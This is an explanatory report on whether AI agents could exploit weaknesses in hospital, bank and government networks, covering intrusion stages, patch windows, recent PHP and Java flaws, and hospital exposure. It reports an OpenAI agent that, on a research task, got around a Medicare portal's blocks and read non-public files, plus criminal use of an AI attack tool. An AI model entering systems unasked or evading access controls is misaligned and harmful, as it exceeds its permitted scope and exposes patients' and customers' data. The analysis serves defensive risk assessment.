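# Could an AI system break into hospital, bank and government networks through existing weaknesses?

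## What it would mean for an AI system to gain access

Criminals and foreign intelligence services have been breaking into the computer networks of hospitals, banks and government offices for decades. The work takes skill, and skilled people are scarce. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that this scarcity gave organisations a good deal of protection. Attackers could spend months on a few valuable targets or use crude automated tools against everyone else, but they could not tailor attacks to thousands of ordinary organisations. An AI system that writes software and operates computers might remove that limit. Could such a system use existing weaknesses to get into the networks that patients, account holders and citizens depend on, and could large-scale harm follow?

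AI systems have already gained access to real systems in at least two of the three sectors. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending accessed files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Criminals using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for security testing, took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to an FBI notice summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The notice is weaker evidence about hospitals. It lists healthcare among the targets, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that it names no hospital breached with the tool. The dispute is therefore over how far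 into networks these systems get, how much they do without a person, and how much harm could result.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Gaining access starts with finding a system the intruder can reach, usually one that faces the internet, such as a login page or a supplier's portal. The intruder then looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, configuration or procedure that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, covers weak procedures as well as faulty code, and several of its definitions include weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also includes features that work as designed but that an attacker can misuse, and user errors such as leaving a default password unchanged.

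A known vulnerability is a published flaw, usually with a fix available, that stays dangerous on every machine without the fix. The patch window is the time between the flaw's publication and the installation of the fix on a given system. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when someone first finds or uses it. Zero-days get more attention, but NCSC observes that attackers of every skill level often turn first to simple tools that anyone can download, because so many organisations neglect basic security.

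An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Intruders often don't need one, because they can get in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity.

Intruders rarely get what they want just by breaking in. They start on one machine, probably not an interesting one, with the rights of an ordinary user or fewer, so they try to gain more rights and move to other machines. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls these steps privilege escalation and lateral movement. It lists them among fifteen goals an attacker may pursue, the last of which is impact, meaning that the attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems and data. The British guide divides an attack into four stages (survey, delivery, breach, affect) and notes that a persistent attacker repeats them, probing again from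 each new position.

### Four levels of access

"Access" can be divided into four kinds, which differ greatly in difficulty. Entry means reading, writing or running something non-public on one system. A foothold is a lasting presence from which the intruder can reach other systems in the network. Administrative control means having the rights of the people who run the network, which official advisories tend to call "privileged access". Disruption is the ability to stop or falsify the service that people depend on.

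An invented hospital, Northmere General, publishes its waiting times from an old web server that nobody has checked for years. An AI agent gets the server to return a settings file. The agent has gained access, but it might not be able to reach anything else. Northmere may rent the server from a hosting firm, with no connection to the systems used on the wards.

Suppose instead that the server sits inside the hospital's own network. To have a foothold, the agent still needs access that survives a restart or a change of password, which MITRE calls persistence, and a route from the server to another system. With that foothold, it can see the appointment system but can't log in to it. It needs to acquire the rights of Northmere's IT staff to gain administrative control. The British guide calls an administrator's account the attacker's "Holy Grail", because an intruder can use it to take over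 further machines and may switch off the monitoring for a while.

An AI agent could gain access to a hospital's network without stopping surgery. Surgeons depend on the network for scans, blood results and patient records, but may not need it for the lights or an anaesthetic machine that was never connected. Staff may also have paper forms and a phone. To stop operations, the agent would have to work out which systems the operating theatre can't do without, reach them, and keep them down for longer than staff can improvise. Reading a file behind a public statistics page falls far short of that, though either could be reported as "AI hacks hospital".

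An attack does not have to go through the levels in order or reach all of them. Someone can disrupt an organisation by flooding its internet connection, without entering its network. A spy can hold administrative control for years and disrupt nothing. Exposing data is also harmful in itself, even without disruption, as in the 2022 breach of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer. Intruders accessed the personal and health-claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail.

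On this scale, the Medicare agent achieved entry. OpenAI said in its notification, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), that the agent read program files and wrote a small test file, and that the company found no sign of ongoing access. The FBI's fastest ARTEX cases were far more serious, going from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this figure is not an average. MITRE uses "foothold" for any first access, including access that ends when the victim changes a password, which can mislead readers of such accounts. The narrower sense, a presence that lasts and allows further access, is more useful for judging danger.

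### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent finds a nurse's password in an old data leak, tries it on Northmere's staff login page, and gets in. No software failed. The owner did not permit this visitor, though, so it is entry, and the vulnerability lies in procedure: nobody reset the password after the leak, and the page asked for no second proof of identity. MITRE likewise counts valid accounts as a means of access. But the case is poor evidence about AI. Anyone who can type could have done it, and it shows more about Northmere's habits with passwords than about the agent's skill. (If the agent had sifted millions of leaked records to find the one that still worked, that would be different.)

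In the other case, the agent follows an address listed on the statistics page and the server gives it a file it should not have served, a spreadsheet of named patients that somebody had put in the wrong folder. This too is entry, because the agent has read something non-public, and NIST's language about accidental triggering fits it well. But the agent did not have to get past a barrier. If the server had refused at first and the agent had varied its requests until it got the same spreadsheet, that would be evidence about how the agent behaves after a refusal. Australian ministers drew much the same line. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, they said that the agent had found a way around the Medicare portal's blocks, while contacts with three other public bodies' websites looked "entirely normal".

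It seems best to record the level of access an AI agent gained and, separately, whether it got in after being denied access. Counting every accidentally exposed spreadsheet it opens as a break-in would overstate the number of break-ins, but omitting all such cases would hide how much data is left unprotected.

### Who is doing the intruding

"An AI gains access" can mean at least three things. In the mildest sense, a person carries out every step of the intrusion and asks a chatbot for help, such as explaining an error or identifying which flaws affect a product. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with AI than without it.

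An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. In a directed intrusion, a person chooses the target, or at least the criminal or spying goal, and AI agents do some or most of the work. The agent contributes mainly by combining techniques, rather than through any single one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the attackers in a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do; the campaign stood out because an agent orchestrated them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment from early that year, still held that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as TechInformed reported. The Medicare and ARTEX cases came later, so that assessment may be out of date.

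An undirected intrusion occurs when an AI agent breaks into a real system that no person asked it to enter. At a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called this "accidental" and contrasted it with people who might use agents the same way on purpose. But the agent had a task, and breaking in served that task, so "accidental" describes what the company intended and leaves open how purposeful the agent's own steps were. If an agent is told to attack a practice target and goes on to attack a real company, that is also an undirected intrusion, because nobody asked it to enter the company's systems.

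An intrusion that begins under human direction can also cause disruption that nobody intended. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, imagines a state that has breached systems critical to food and water supplies, then loses control of an AI agent there and causes an outage it never wanted.

### Can it, would it, and can it reach the target?

The British guide says that an attack takes capability, motivation and opportunity. For AI systems, "propensity" is a better word than "motivation" because it describes what a system tends to do without making a claim about its inner life. Capability is whether the system can carry out the intrusion, propensity is whether it would do so unasked, and opportunity is whether it can reach the target. Opportunity depends on the tools and connections the system's operator gives it and on what the target leaves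 exposed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses almost the same division. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code makes developers examine a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its setting lets it do) as well as its capabilities. A summary by the law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skill under capabilities and "lawlessness" under propensities.

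In a directed intrusion, a person supplies the motive and the model only has to comply. The model's refusals might prevent the intrusion, but they are weak protection if the attacker uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, because anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's controls. An undirected intrusion also requires the model to have a propensity to break in without being told to. A high score on a hacking test is therefore weak evidence that an agent would break into a hospital's network while looking up a statistic, and an agent that would never do so unprompted may still be very useful to an attacker. The target's owner can do little about a model's capability or propensity, but can do much to limit its opportunity.

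### The five premises

The argument that AI systems could cause large-scale harm by this route rests on five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Hospitals, banks and public bodies have exploitable weaknesses, and these stay open. Scans of exposed systems, audits and measured patch windows bear on this. Raw counts of published flaws do not settle it, since a flaw matters only where somebody runs the software, an intruder can reach it and nobody has fixed it. Data showing that organisations usually close their exposed flaws before attackers arrive would refute the claim.

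2. AI systems can find and use those weaknesses. The evidence comes from trials in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks and defences, from work on real software, and from the logs of actual intrusions. Failures count against the claim, but less than one might think. Zhuo and colleagues' central point is that cheap attempts make low success rates worthwhile. Suppose an agent succeeds once in a hundred tries: set against 5,000 organisations, it would enter about fifty. The same agent is a poor bet against any particular hospital. "Could it get into this one?" and "could it get into some?" are different questions, and people on opposite sides of the debate are often answering different ones.

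3. Entry can be turned into control. Here the useful evidence is a complete path, in a realistic test network or an investigator's reconstruction of a real case, from the first machine to administrative rights. Cases where the agent got in and then stuck, because the network was in sealed compartments or the agent lost its way, tell against it.

4. Control can cause large-scale harm. This claim concerns hospitals and payment systems more than AI, so outages that human attackers caused are fair evidence, and so are records of how well staff coped without computers. Harm can grow large through many separate intrusions, through a supply-chain compromise (reaching many organisations by breaking into a supplier or software they share), or through one failure setting off others. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure, call the last of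 these cross-system cascade risk, and warn that shared software can carry a failure along paths that a map of physical connections would miss. Quick recovery and working fallbacks would count against the claim.

5. Defences will not stop enough of it in time. To test this, one has to compare the speed of intrusions with the speed of detection, patching and recovery, while both sides use AI. A cyber range with no defenders in it can support claims 2 and 3 and is silent on this one. Real incidents have the opposite fault: a break-in that does damage tends to become public, while the hospital that blocked the same attack on a Tuesday afternoon has no reason to announce it, and may not know what it blocked.

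## Software flaws, stolen passwords and the time they stay open

Nobody seriously disputes that hospitals, banks and public bodies have weaknesses in their systems. The first premise also requires those weaknesses to stay open long enough for someone to use them. How long a weakness stays open depends on what kind it is, and even more on who is responsible for closing it.

### Kinds of weakness

The most familiar weakness is software with a fix that nobody has installed. In January 2026 Oracle fixed a flaw in its web-server software that had the highest possible severity score. The security firm CloudSEK had set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. It logged the first attempt to use the flaw on 22 January, the day somebody published a working exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Rapidly Weaponize Critical Oracle WebLogic RCE, Honeypot Study Finds*. Attackers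 also tried flaws from 2017 and 2020 on the decoy. Automated attempts take so little effort that this doesn't prove the old flaws often work, but presumably some servers still have them.

Unsupported software is worse, because there may be no fix to install. In November 2026 attackers were probing for a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an add-on that some older websites use to protect their forms. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) explains that the project has not been updated for many years, so a fix is unlikely. Owners have to replace the add-on, but they can only do that if they know they have it. Components like this tend to stay in old applications long after their developers stop maintaining them.

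Default passwords persist because devices work without anyone changing them. Sonu Shankar, president of the security vendor Phosphorus, said in 2025 that 70% of the connected devices his company finds (cameras, printers and the like) still use the default password, and that 26% are past the end of their supported life. SC Media's *Botnets driving attacks on PHP servers, IoT devices, cloud gateways* quotes these figures without saying how Phosphorus chose the devices, so they are a rough indication at best. Sometimes the owner cannot change the credentials. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a flaw in Cisco's Expressway, a gateway for calls and meetings, as a case of credentials built into the product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, the Russian firm F6 says it investigated an attack in which intruders took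 over two internet-facing Expressway devices and used one to reach two more inside the organisation's network.

Administrators also leave the pages they use to manage a system open to the whole internet, probably so they can log in from anywhere. CyberExperts (2026) reports that attackers used a flaw in Check Point's security-management software in July 2026, and that it worked only where the owner had left the software open in this way and had not restricted which machines could connect. Owners can close this kind of weakness by changing their settings, even before anyone has discovered the flaw behind the page.

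Other weaknesses lie with suppliers. Optimizely sells a service for testing versions of a web page, and its customers' pages load a script from its servers. In November 2026 a researcher found malicious code in the scripts of 178 organisations, including the bank HSBC. The code could copy payment card numbers as visitors typed them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Even if HSBC had patched every machine it owned, its customers could still have received that script.

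Finally, attackers can deceive staff. An intruder phones a help desk, pretends to be an employee and asks for a new password. Help desks can't refuse every such request, because real employees do lose their passwords. The security company CrowdStrike saw twice as many intrusions begin with a deceptive phone call in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. The magazine also reports that AI-generated voices have helped the callers.

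Even perfect patching would leave several of these weaknesses open. But most of the evidence on how long weaknesses last is about software flaws, because patching is the part researchers can measure from outside.

### How a flaw becomes public

Someone who finds a flaw in good faith usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a fix, and the two sides agree on a date to publish it together with a description of the flaw. Publication lets owners protect themselves, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. The days just after a fix comes out are therefore among the riskiest for anyone who hasn't installed it.

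Most published flaws get a severity score from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS. The score combines how much damage an attacker could do with how hard the attack is, for example whether it requires a login. It does not predict whether anyone will attack. Organisations can check CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that CISA has evidence attackers are already using.

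Federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws in the catalogue by a deadline. The shortest deadline CISA can set is three days, which it rarely uses, Circuit Magazine reports. Private hospitals and banks don't have to meet these deadlines, but they can use the catalogue to decide what to patch first.

The catalogue can list a flaw months after attacks begin. SecurityWeek notes that attackers had been exploiting the Oracle flaw since January, but CISA added it only on 24 August, with a deadline of 27 August. A hospital that waited for the listing would have left the flaw open for seven months, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe to leave unpatched.

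### How soon attackers arrive

CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that 88% of the exploitation it studied came within 48 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this is a share of the exploits of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of the year, and the 48 hours run from "release". The figure excludes flaws that nobody attacked and break-ins with stolen passwords. It therefore doesn't show that attackers use 88% of new flaws within two days, or that a hospital that patches on the third day has an 88% chance of being too late. If CrowdStrike counted only flaws disclosed in the same six months, it would also have missed later attacks on them, which would raise the share.

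Still, it suggests that most attackers who use a newly published flaw do so before the next routine monthly or even weekly maintenance. CrowdStrike's researchers also said that this pattern predates the use of frontier AI in vulnerability research. In December 2025, for instance, two groups linked to China began exploiting a flaw in widely used web software within a day of its disclosure. This speed is therefore the baseline for measuring any effect of AI. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation further.

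Ransomware gangs, which encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, work at the same pace. Microsoft has tracked a group it calls Storm-1175, whose recent intrusions hit healthcare organisations heavily and also reached finance firms. The group used one flaw in SAP business software a day after the flaw was disclosed. It typically took five or six days to go from first access to deploying ransomware across the network, and in some cases only one. It had a zero-day at least three times, twice a full week before the flaw became public.

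Quick patching does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. On 29 January 2026, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in its software for managing an organisation's mobile phones. By then, intruders had already breached the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, probably through one of these flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Ivanti EPMM exploitation* (2026). In the following days, someone planted dormant back doors in systems that were still unpatched, apparently for other criminals to use later. Installing the fix does not by itself remove an intruder who is already inside, so the Dutch cyber security centre told every user of the product to assume a breach and investigate.

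### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by just under 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Its maintainers had known for two years about a weakness in how it handles errors. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that they did not see it as an immediate concern and debated how best to fix it. The foundation that looks after PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

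In August 2026, researchers at two security firms, the small California company Calif and Google-owned Wiz, turned weaknesses in PHP into working attacks that could take over a server without a login. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used its own AI agent with that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. Some of the underlying problems came to light in 2024, but people then judged them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

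This is different from finding an unknown flaw. Any large software project has a backlog of bugs that somebody set aside as impractical to attack, assuming that attackers had limited time and patience. Those judgements may need to be revisited. However, Calif's work relied partly on human expertise, and one of its researchers cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

The PHP Foundation had planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October, but released them a day early after details spread online and Calif accidentally published a video of an attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before any fix was available.

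Many organisations took their sites down while they patched. A minister told the House of Lords that 32 British government services were unavailable, largely as a precaution, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had sent 50,000 notifications, according to News' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026). The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) reports that numerous Dutch hospitals took their websites offline and the Japanese lender Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some internet services. Downing Street said no large critical services were affected. But people in all three sectors temporarily lost some services because of a flaw, without anyone having to break in.

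The attacks were less successful than many had feared. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, there were still no public reports of a successful break-in at a real organisation on 26 October, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. One researcher had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to break into. The first documented success against real targets came soon afterwards, when hackers linked to China combined the PHP flaws with another in Linux to take full control of 25 servers in four countries, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities*. Researchers at the security firm Tenable explained that mass attacks are difficult because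 an attacker has to adapt each intrusion to the target's configuration.

Twenty-five is very small compared with the number of exposed machines. On 30 October the scanning company Censys still found 29.6 million PHP services running vulnerable versions. That is a high estimate, since most servers don't reveal their version and some Linux distributions install a fix without changing the version number. About 24 million of the services were running versions that the PHP Foundation no longer maintains.

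### How many machines are still open after two days?

Suppose, as an illustration, that organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. The share still open after *t* days is then one half raised to the power *t*/10. Out of 1,000 affected servers, about 870 would still be open after 48 hours, 500 after ten days and 125 after 30 days. Patching twice as fast, with a half-life of five days, would reduce the number open after 48 hours only to about 760.

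The 87% is a share of machines and CrowdStrike's 88% is a share of attacks, so their similarity is a coincidence and multiplying them would be meaningless.

Real patching can be both better and worse than the illustration. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 live websites that did not show a fixed version of PHP on 22 October. It compared cloud networks, where each owner installs their own updates, with managed hosting, where the hosting company installs them.

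| Case | Still open after 2 days | Still open after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: half patched every ten days | 87% | 38% |
| Cloud servers, updated by their owners (IPinfo) | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Managed hosting, updated by the host (IPinfo) | 4.4% | 3.6% |

At two days, the hypothetical rate matches the cloud servers almost exactly. After that they diverge, because a constant half-life assumes that owners who haven't yet patched are as likely to do so next week as the early patchers were this week. On the cloud servers, more than half of the two weeks' patching happened in the first two days, and then it nearly stopped. Sites that were four or more releases behind before the news broke did worse than average, with 16 to 18% showing the fix after two weeks. Some owners may have applied a fix that didn't change the version number, although IPinfo tried to exclude such cases.

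The managed-hosting result is the best evidence against the first premise. When one competent company could update every site at once, it closed nearly every hole within two days, and the website owners did not have to do anything. A hospital's public website might well be on such a network, but its records system and laboratory machines are unlikely to be, and they are harder to update than a website.

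### Java4Shell and the hospitals

Java is another very common programming language, and about 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, have the software that runs it. On 17 November 2026 Calif published a flaw in that software, which it named Java4Shell. An attacker could use it to crash a program, read secrets from its memory or, with more work, take over the server without logging in.

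Calif's Quang Luong found the Java flaw with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), he directed the agent to the more complicated parts of the code, and most of its early findings were useless, but it flagged the bug after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. Calif says the discovery took an hour and the first working exploit another two, for less than $200 in model fees, as quoted in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). The model was GPT-6 Cyber, a version built for security work, according to Financial Express, citing the Financial Times.

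The $200 excludes the largest cost, which is human expertise. *Critical Java flaw that AI found in an hour*, from Cybernews, reports that, according to Calif's researchers, an expert still had to direct the work and choose the strategy. The money also bought only one working exploit, and each product that runs on Java needs its own. Calif demonstrated takeovers of six widely used products, including two that manage logins for other systems, but did not release those exploits. Most outside researchers reproduced only the underlying memory fault. Wiz, however, says it built an exploit in two hours with AI, and warns that determined attackers may use AI to tailor exploits to particular targets, including software that an organisation wrote in-house. The need to adapt exploits to each target has held back mass attacks so far, but that work could then become much cheaper.

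Clues to the flaw were public for months before it was fixed. A Java user reported unexplained crashes on 9 June, and a developer found their cause on 8 September, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). Calif reported the flaw to Oracle, which leads Java's maintenance, on 24 October. The fix came on 17 November, 161 days after the first crash report, and Calif publicly disclosed the flaw that day because details had leaked.

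Oracle scored the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and Calif scored it 9.2. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*, Oracle used version 3.1 of the scale and Calif used version 4.0, so the scores are not directly comparable. Oracle rated the attack as highly complex, which lowers the score. The flaw affects only fairly recent versions of Java on recent Intel and AMD processors, so, unusually, some organisations with older software were safer.

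American hospitals hurried to patch Java. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said hospital teams were scanning internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing applications for vulnerable copies. The association knew of no harm to any hospital's operations, according to UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*. Java is part of the electronic records systems from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

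Northmere General, the invented hospital from earlier, shows why an urgent fix can still take weeks. After reading CISA's warning, its IT staff first have to find out where they have Java. Many suppliers bundle a copy inside their own products, and CISA warned that these copies may not be listed separately in an inventory. Next, the staff need a fix for each copy. Two days after the disclosure, Red Hat, a major Linux supplier, had none for its enterprise versions, according to GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026). Then the staff must restart every program that runs on Java. For the records system, that means agreeing on a time with the wards and having a plan in case it fails to restart.

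That last worry is reasonable. IPinfo reports that, according to the Director of National Intelligence, a days-long outage hit the internal network of the US National Security Agency in the same month, and patching kept some of its systems from coming back up. If this can happen even at the NSA, a hospital that tests a fix for a week before installing it is hardly being careless. With every fix, it has to weigh a small chance of an intrusion against a small chance of breaking its own records system.

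An organization can run flawed software without being open to attack. GitLab, which hosts other companies' code, found one affected component in its own systems and concluded that nobody could exploit it there. A hospital can learn whether it is exposed only by checking, which also takes time.

So far attackers have made little use of Java4Shell. On 18 November there were no reports of attacks. A day later several security firms were seeing attempts but no confirmed successes, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*. On 30 November CrowdSec, which runs a network of attack detectors, still reported no mass exploitation. Over five days, more than 16,000 of its detectors had produced one match in total, from an address the company considers safe. CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue as of 27 November, although the Oracle case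 shows that a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

Two weeks without known attacks is a short test. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, thinks the difficulty of the attack gives administrators some time, but he expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years. He has an interest in people taking his company's discovery seriously, but his estimate is fairly believable because some PHP servers have not been updated since their version went out of support.

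### Does finding flaws with AI also remove them?

Both stories could be seen as good news. Researchers found the flaws before criminals were known to be using them, the makers fixed them, and anyone who installs the current version is permanently safe from them. If AI systems keep finding old bugs at this rate, fewer should remain. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that more long-lived bugs will surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

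He may be right about the software, but a discovery protects a machine only when somebody installs the fix. Suppose a researcher finds an unknown flaw in 1,000 websites, and the maker publishes a fix. Two weeks later, at IPinfo's managed-hosting rate, 964 sites are safe and 36 still have a flaw that attackers can now read about. At the cloud rate, 227 are safe and 773 are exposed. The discovery has helped the first group, but most sites in the second may be worse off than when nobody knew about the flaw. The abandoned website add-on will probably never get a fix, so publishing its flaw helps only the owners who replace it.

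Keeping flaws secret offers little protection when others can find them cheaply. If Calif can find a flaw in an hour for under $200, a criminal group with a similar model and a competent researcher may find the same one, and it would have no reason to tell Oracle. OpenAI and Wiz each found the PHP flaws independently of Calif. Publishing a fix is still the better choice for most flaws, although it moves the burden to whoever has to install it.

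That burden is growing quickly. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, against about 4,000 a month in 2025, IPinfo reports. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, says programs that once yielded a few flaws a year now yield several a week. CrowdStrike thinks frontier models are probably contributing to the rise. Most of these flaws will be in software that a given hospital doesn't have, but someone there still has to work out which ones matter. AI might also take over some of the testing and repair, which would reduce the workload. Until it does, each discovery mainly benefits organisations that already patch quickly, while a hospital that was already struggling has about four times as many new flaws to sort through.

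## Hospitals and their suppliers

Hospitals have a hard time finding a quiet hour to patch their computers because staff are using most of them to treat patients. The electronic health record holds each patient's history, test results and prescriptions, and doctors use it to send orders to the wards, the pharmacy and the laboratory. The laboratory's software matches samples to patients and returns the results, and imaging systems store X-rays and scans. Infusion pumps, bedside monitors, drug cabinets, and appointment and billing systems are often on the network too. Staff log in from home, and outside companies log in to maintain the equipment they sold. Some of these companies also keep the hospital's data on their own servers.

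Some system failures affect patients much sooner than others. A hospital with enough cash can go weeks without sending a bill, though many American providers ran short after the 2024 attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare. A doctor can write a prescription on paper. But a CT scan is no use until someone can see it on a screen. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examined 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In the first week, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%, more than for any other outpatient service, and 26% fewer patients arrived at emergency departments by ambulance. Clinical staffing did not change, so the hospitals had presumably lost the use of their equipment and records.

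Radiotherapy depends on the network even more, since the machine follows a treatment plan that exists only as a computer file. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiation therapy, describes attacks on a supplier whose cloud storage served more than 40 health systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, could not treat over 200 cancer patients for more than a week. It couldn't repair the supplier's systems, so it transferred patients to nearby hospitals. A proton therapy centre recovered faster from an attack on its own network. The attack disabled its planning systems and phones on a Monday, and by Friday the centre could treat 40 patients.

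### Old devices and small hospitals

A hospital buys a scanner together with the computer and software that run it, and the maker tests and certifies that combination. If the hospital's IT staff install an operating-system update themselves, the scanner runs in a state that nobody has tested, so they normally wait for the maker to approve the update. Suppose Northmere General, the invented hospital, bought a scanner in 2012 and expects to use it for 15 years, but support for its operating system ended in 2020. For the last seven of those years, Northmere has to choose between replacing an expensive machine that still works well and running one that it can't patch. It can reduce the danger by isolating the scanner from the rest of the network, although doctors still need to get the images out.

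Express Computer's *SonicWall report highlights persistent cybersecurity risks facing healthcare sector* (2026) says that many connected devices can't run ordinary security software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Healthcare Sector Records Tenfold Increase in Cyber-Attacks* (2026), Britain's National Health Service (NHS) relies so heavily on Java-based clinical applications that hospitals can't patch or replace them on a normal schedule.

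Hospitals leave most of their known weaknesses open. TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats* (2026) gives figures from Fortified Health Security, a company that works for healthcare organisations. The company's critical and high-risk findings rose by 60% in the first half of 2026, while the remediation rate fell from 23.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 6.4% a year later. If these rates apply to the critical and high-risk findings, organisations used to fix about 23 out of every 100 serious weaknesses and now fix about 10 out of 160. Better detection alone can't explain the lower rate, because the number of repairs has fallen too. These figures come from one company, but they are about as direct a measure of the first premise as anyone has published for this sector.

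Small hospitals have the least money for security. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) lists low patient numbers, rising supply costs and changes in federal policy among the pressures on rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many poor and uninsured patients). Security also has a large fixed cost, because a hospital with 25 beds needs someone watching its network for intruders overnight just as much as one with 900 does.

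Attackers have mostly not preferred small hospitals. "Critical access hospitals", an official American category for small and mostly rural hospitals, made up 6.8% of the attacked hospitals and 28.2% of the others in the same states but different referral regions, according to the appendix to the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, the ransomware study by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay. Perhaps criminals wanted victims who could pay, or perhaps attacks on small hospitals got less publicity. If the scarcity of skilled attackers protected small hospitals, as Zhuo and colleagues' argument implies, these hospitals have the most to lose from cheap AI agents.

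### How many attacks succeed

Published counts of cyberattacks on American healthcare range from dozens to hundreds. The research company Comparitech confirmed 134 ransomware attacks on healthcare providers in 2025, which exposed 11.7 million records (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack*, 2026). Federal agencies give higher numbers (Dilworth, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*, 2026), and the US Health Management Academy gives a much lower one (The National, *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?*, 2026).

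| What the count covers | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ransomware attacks on US providers (Comparitech) | 2025 | 134 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Ransomware reports to the FBI about healthcare organisations | 2025 | 460 | Dilworth |
| Major breaches of patient data reported to the US health department | 2025 | 710 | Dilworth |
| Cyber attacks that disrupted patient care (Health Management Academy) | January 2022 to September 2026 | more than 65 | The National |
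| Ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations worldwide (Comparitech) | January to June 2026 | 410 | TechTarget |

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care, so the low number does not mean that hospitals usually avoid disruption. The number may be low partly because "providers" and "healthcare organisations" also include clinics and others with no wards to disrupt. The Academy may also have counted only the larger cases. Confirmation also takes time. Cookeville Regional Medical Center, a 309-bed hospital in Tennessee, detected its intrusion in July 2025 and began writing to about 337,000 patients in April 2026.

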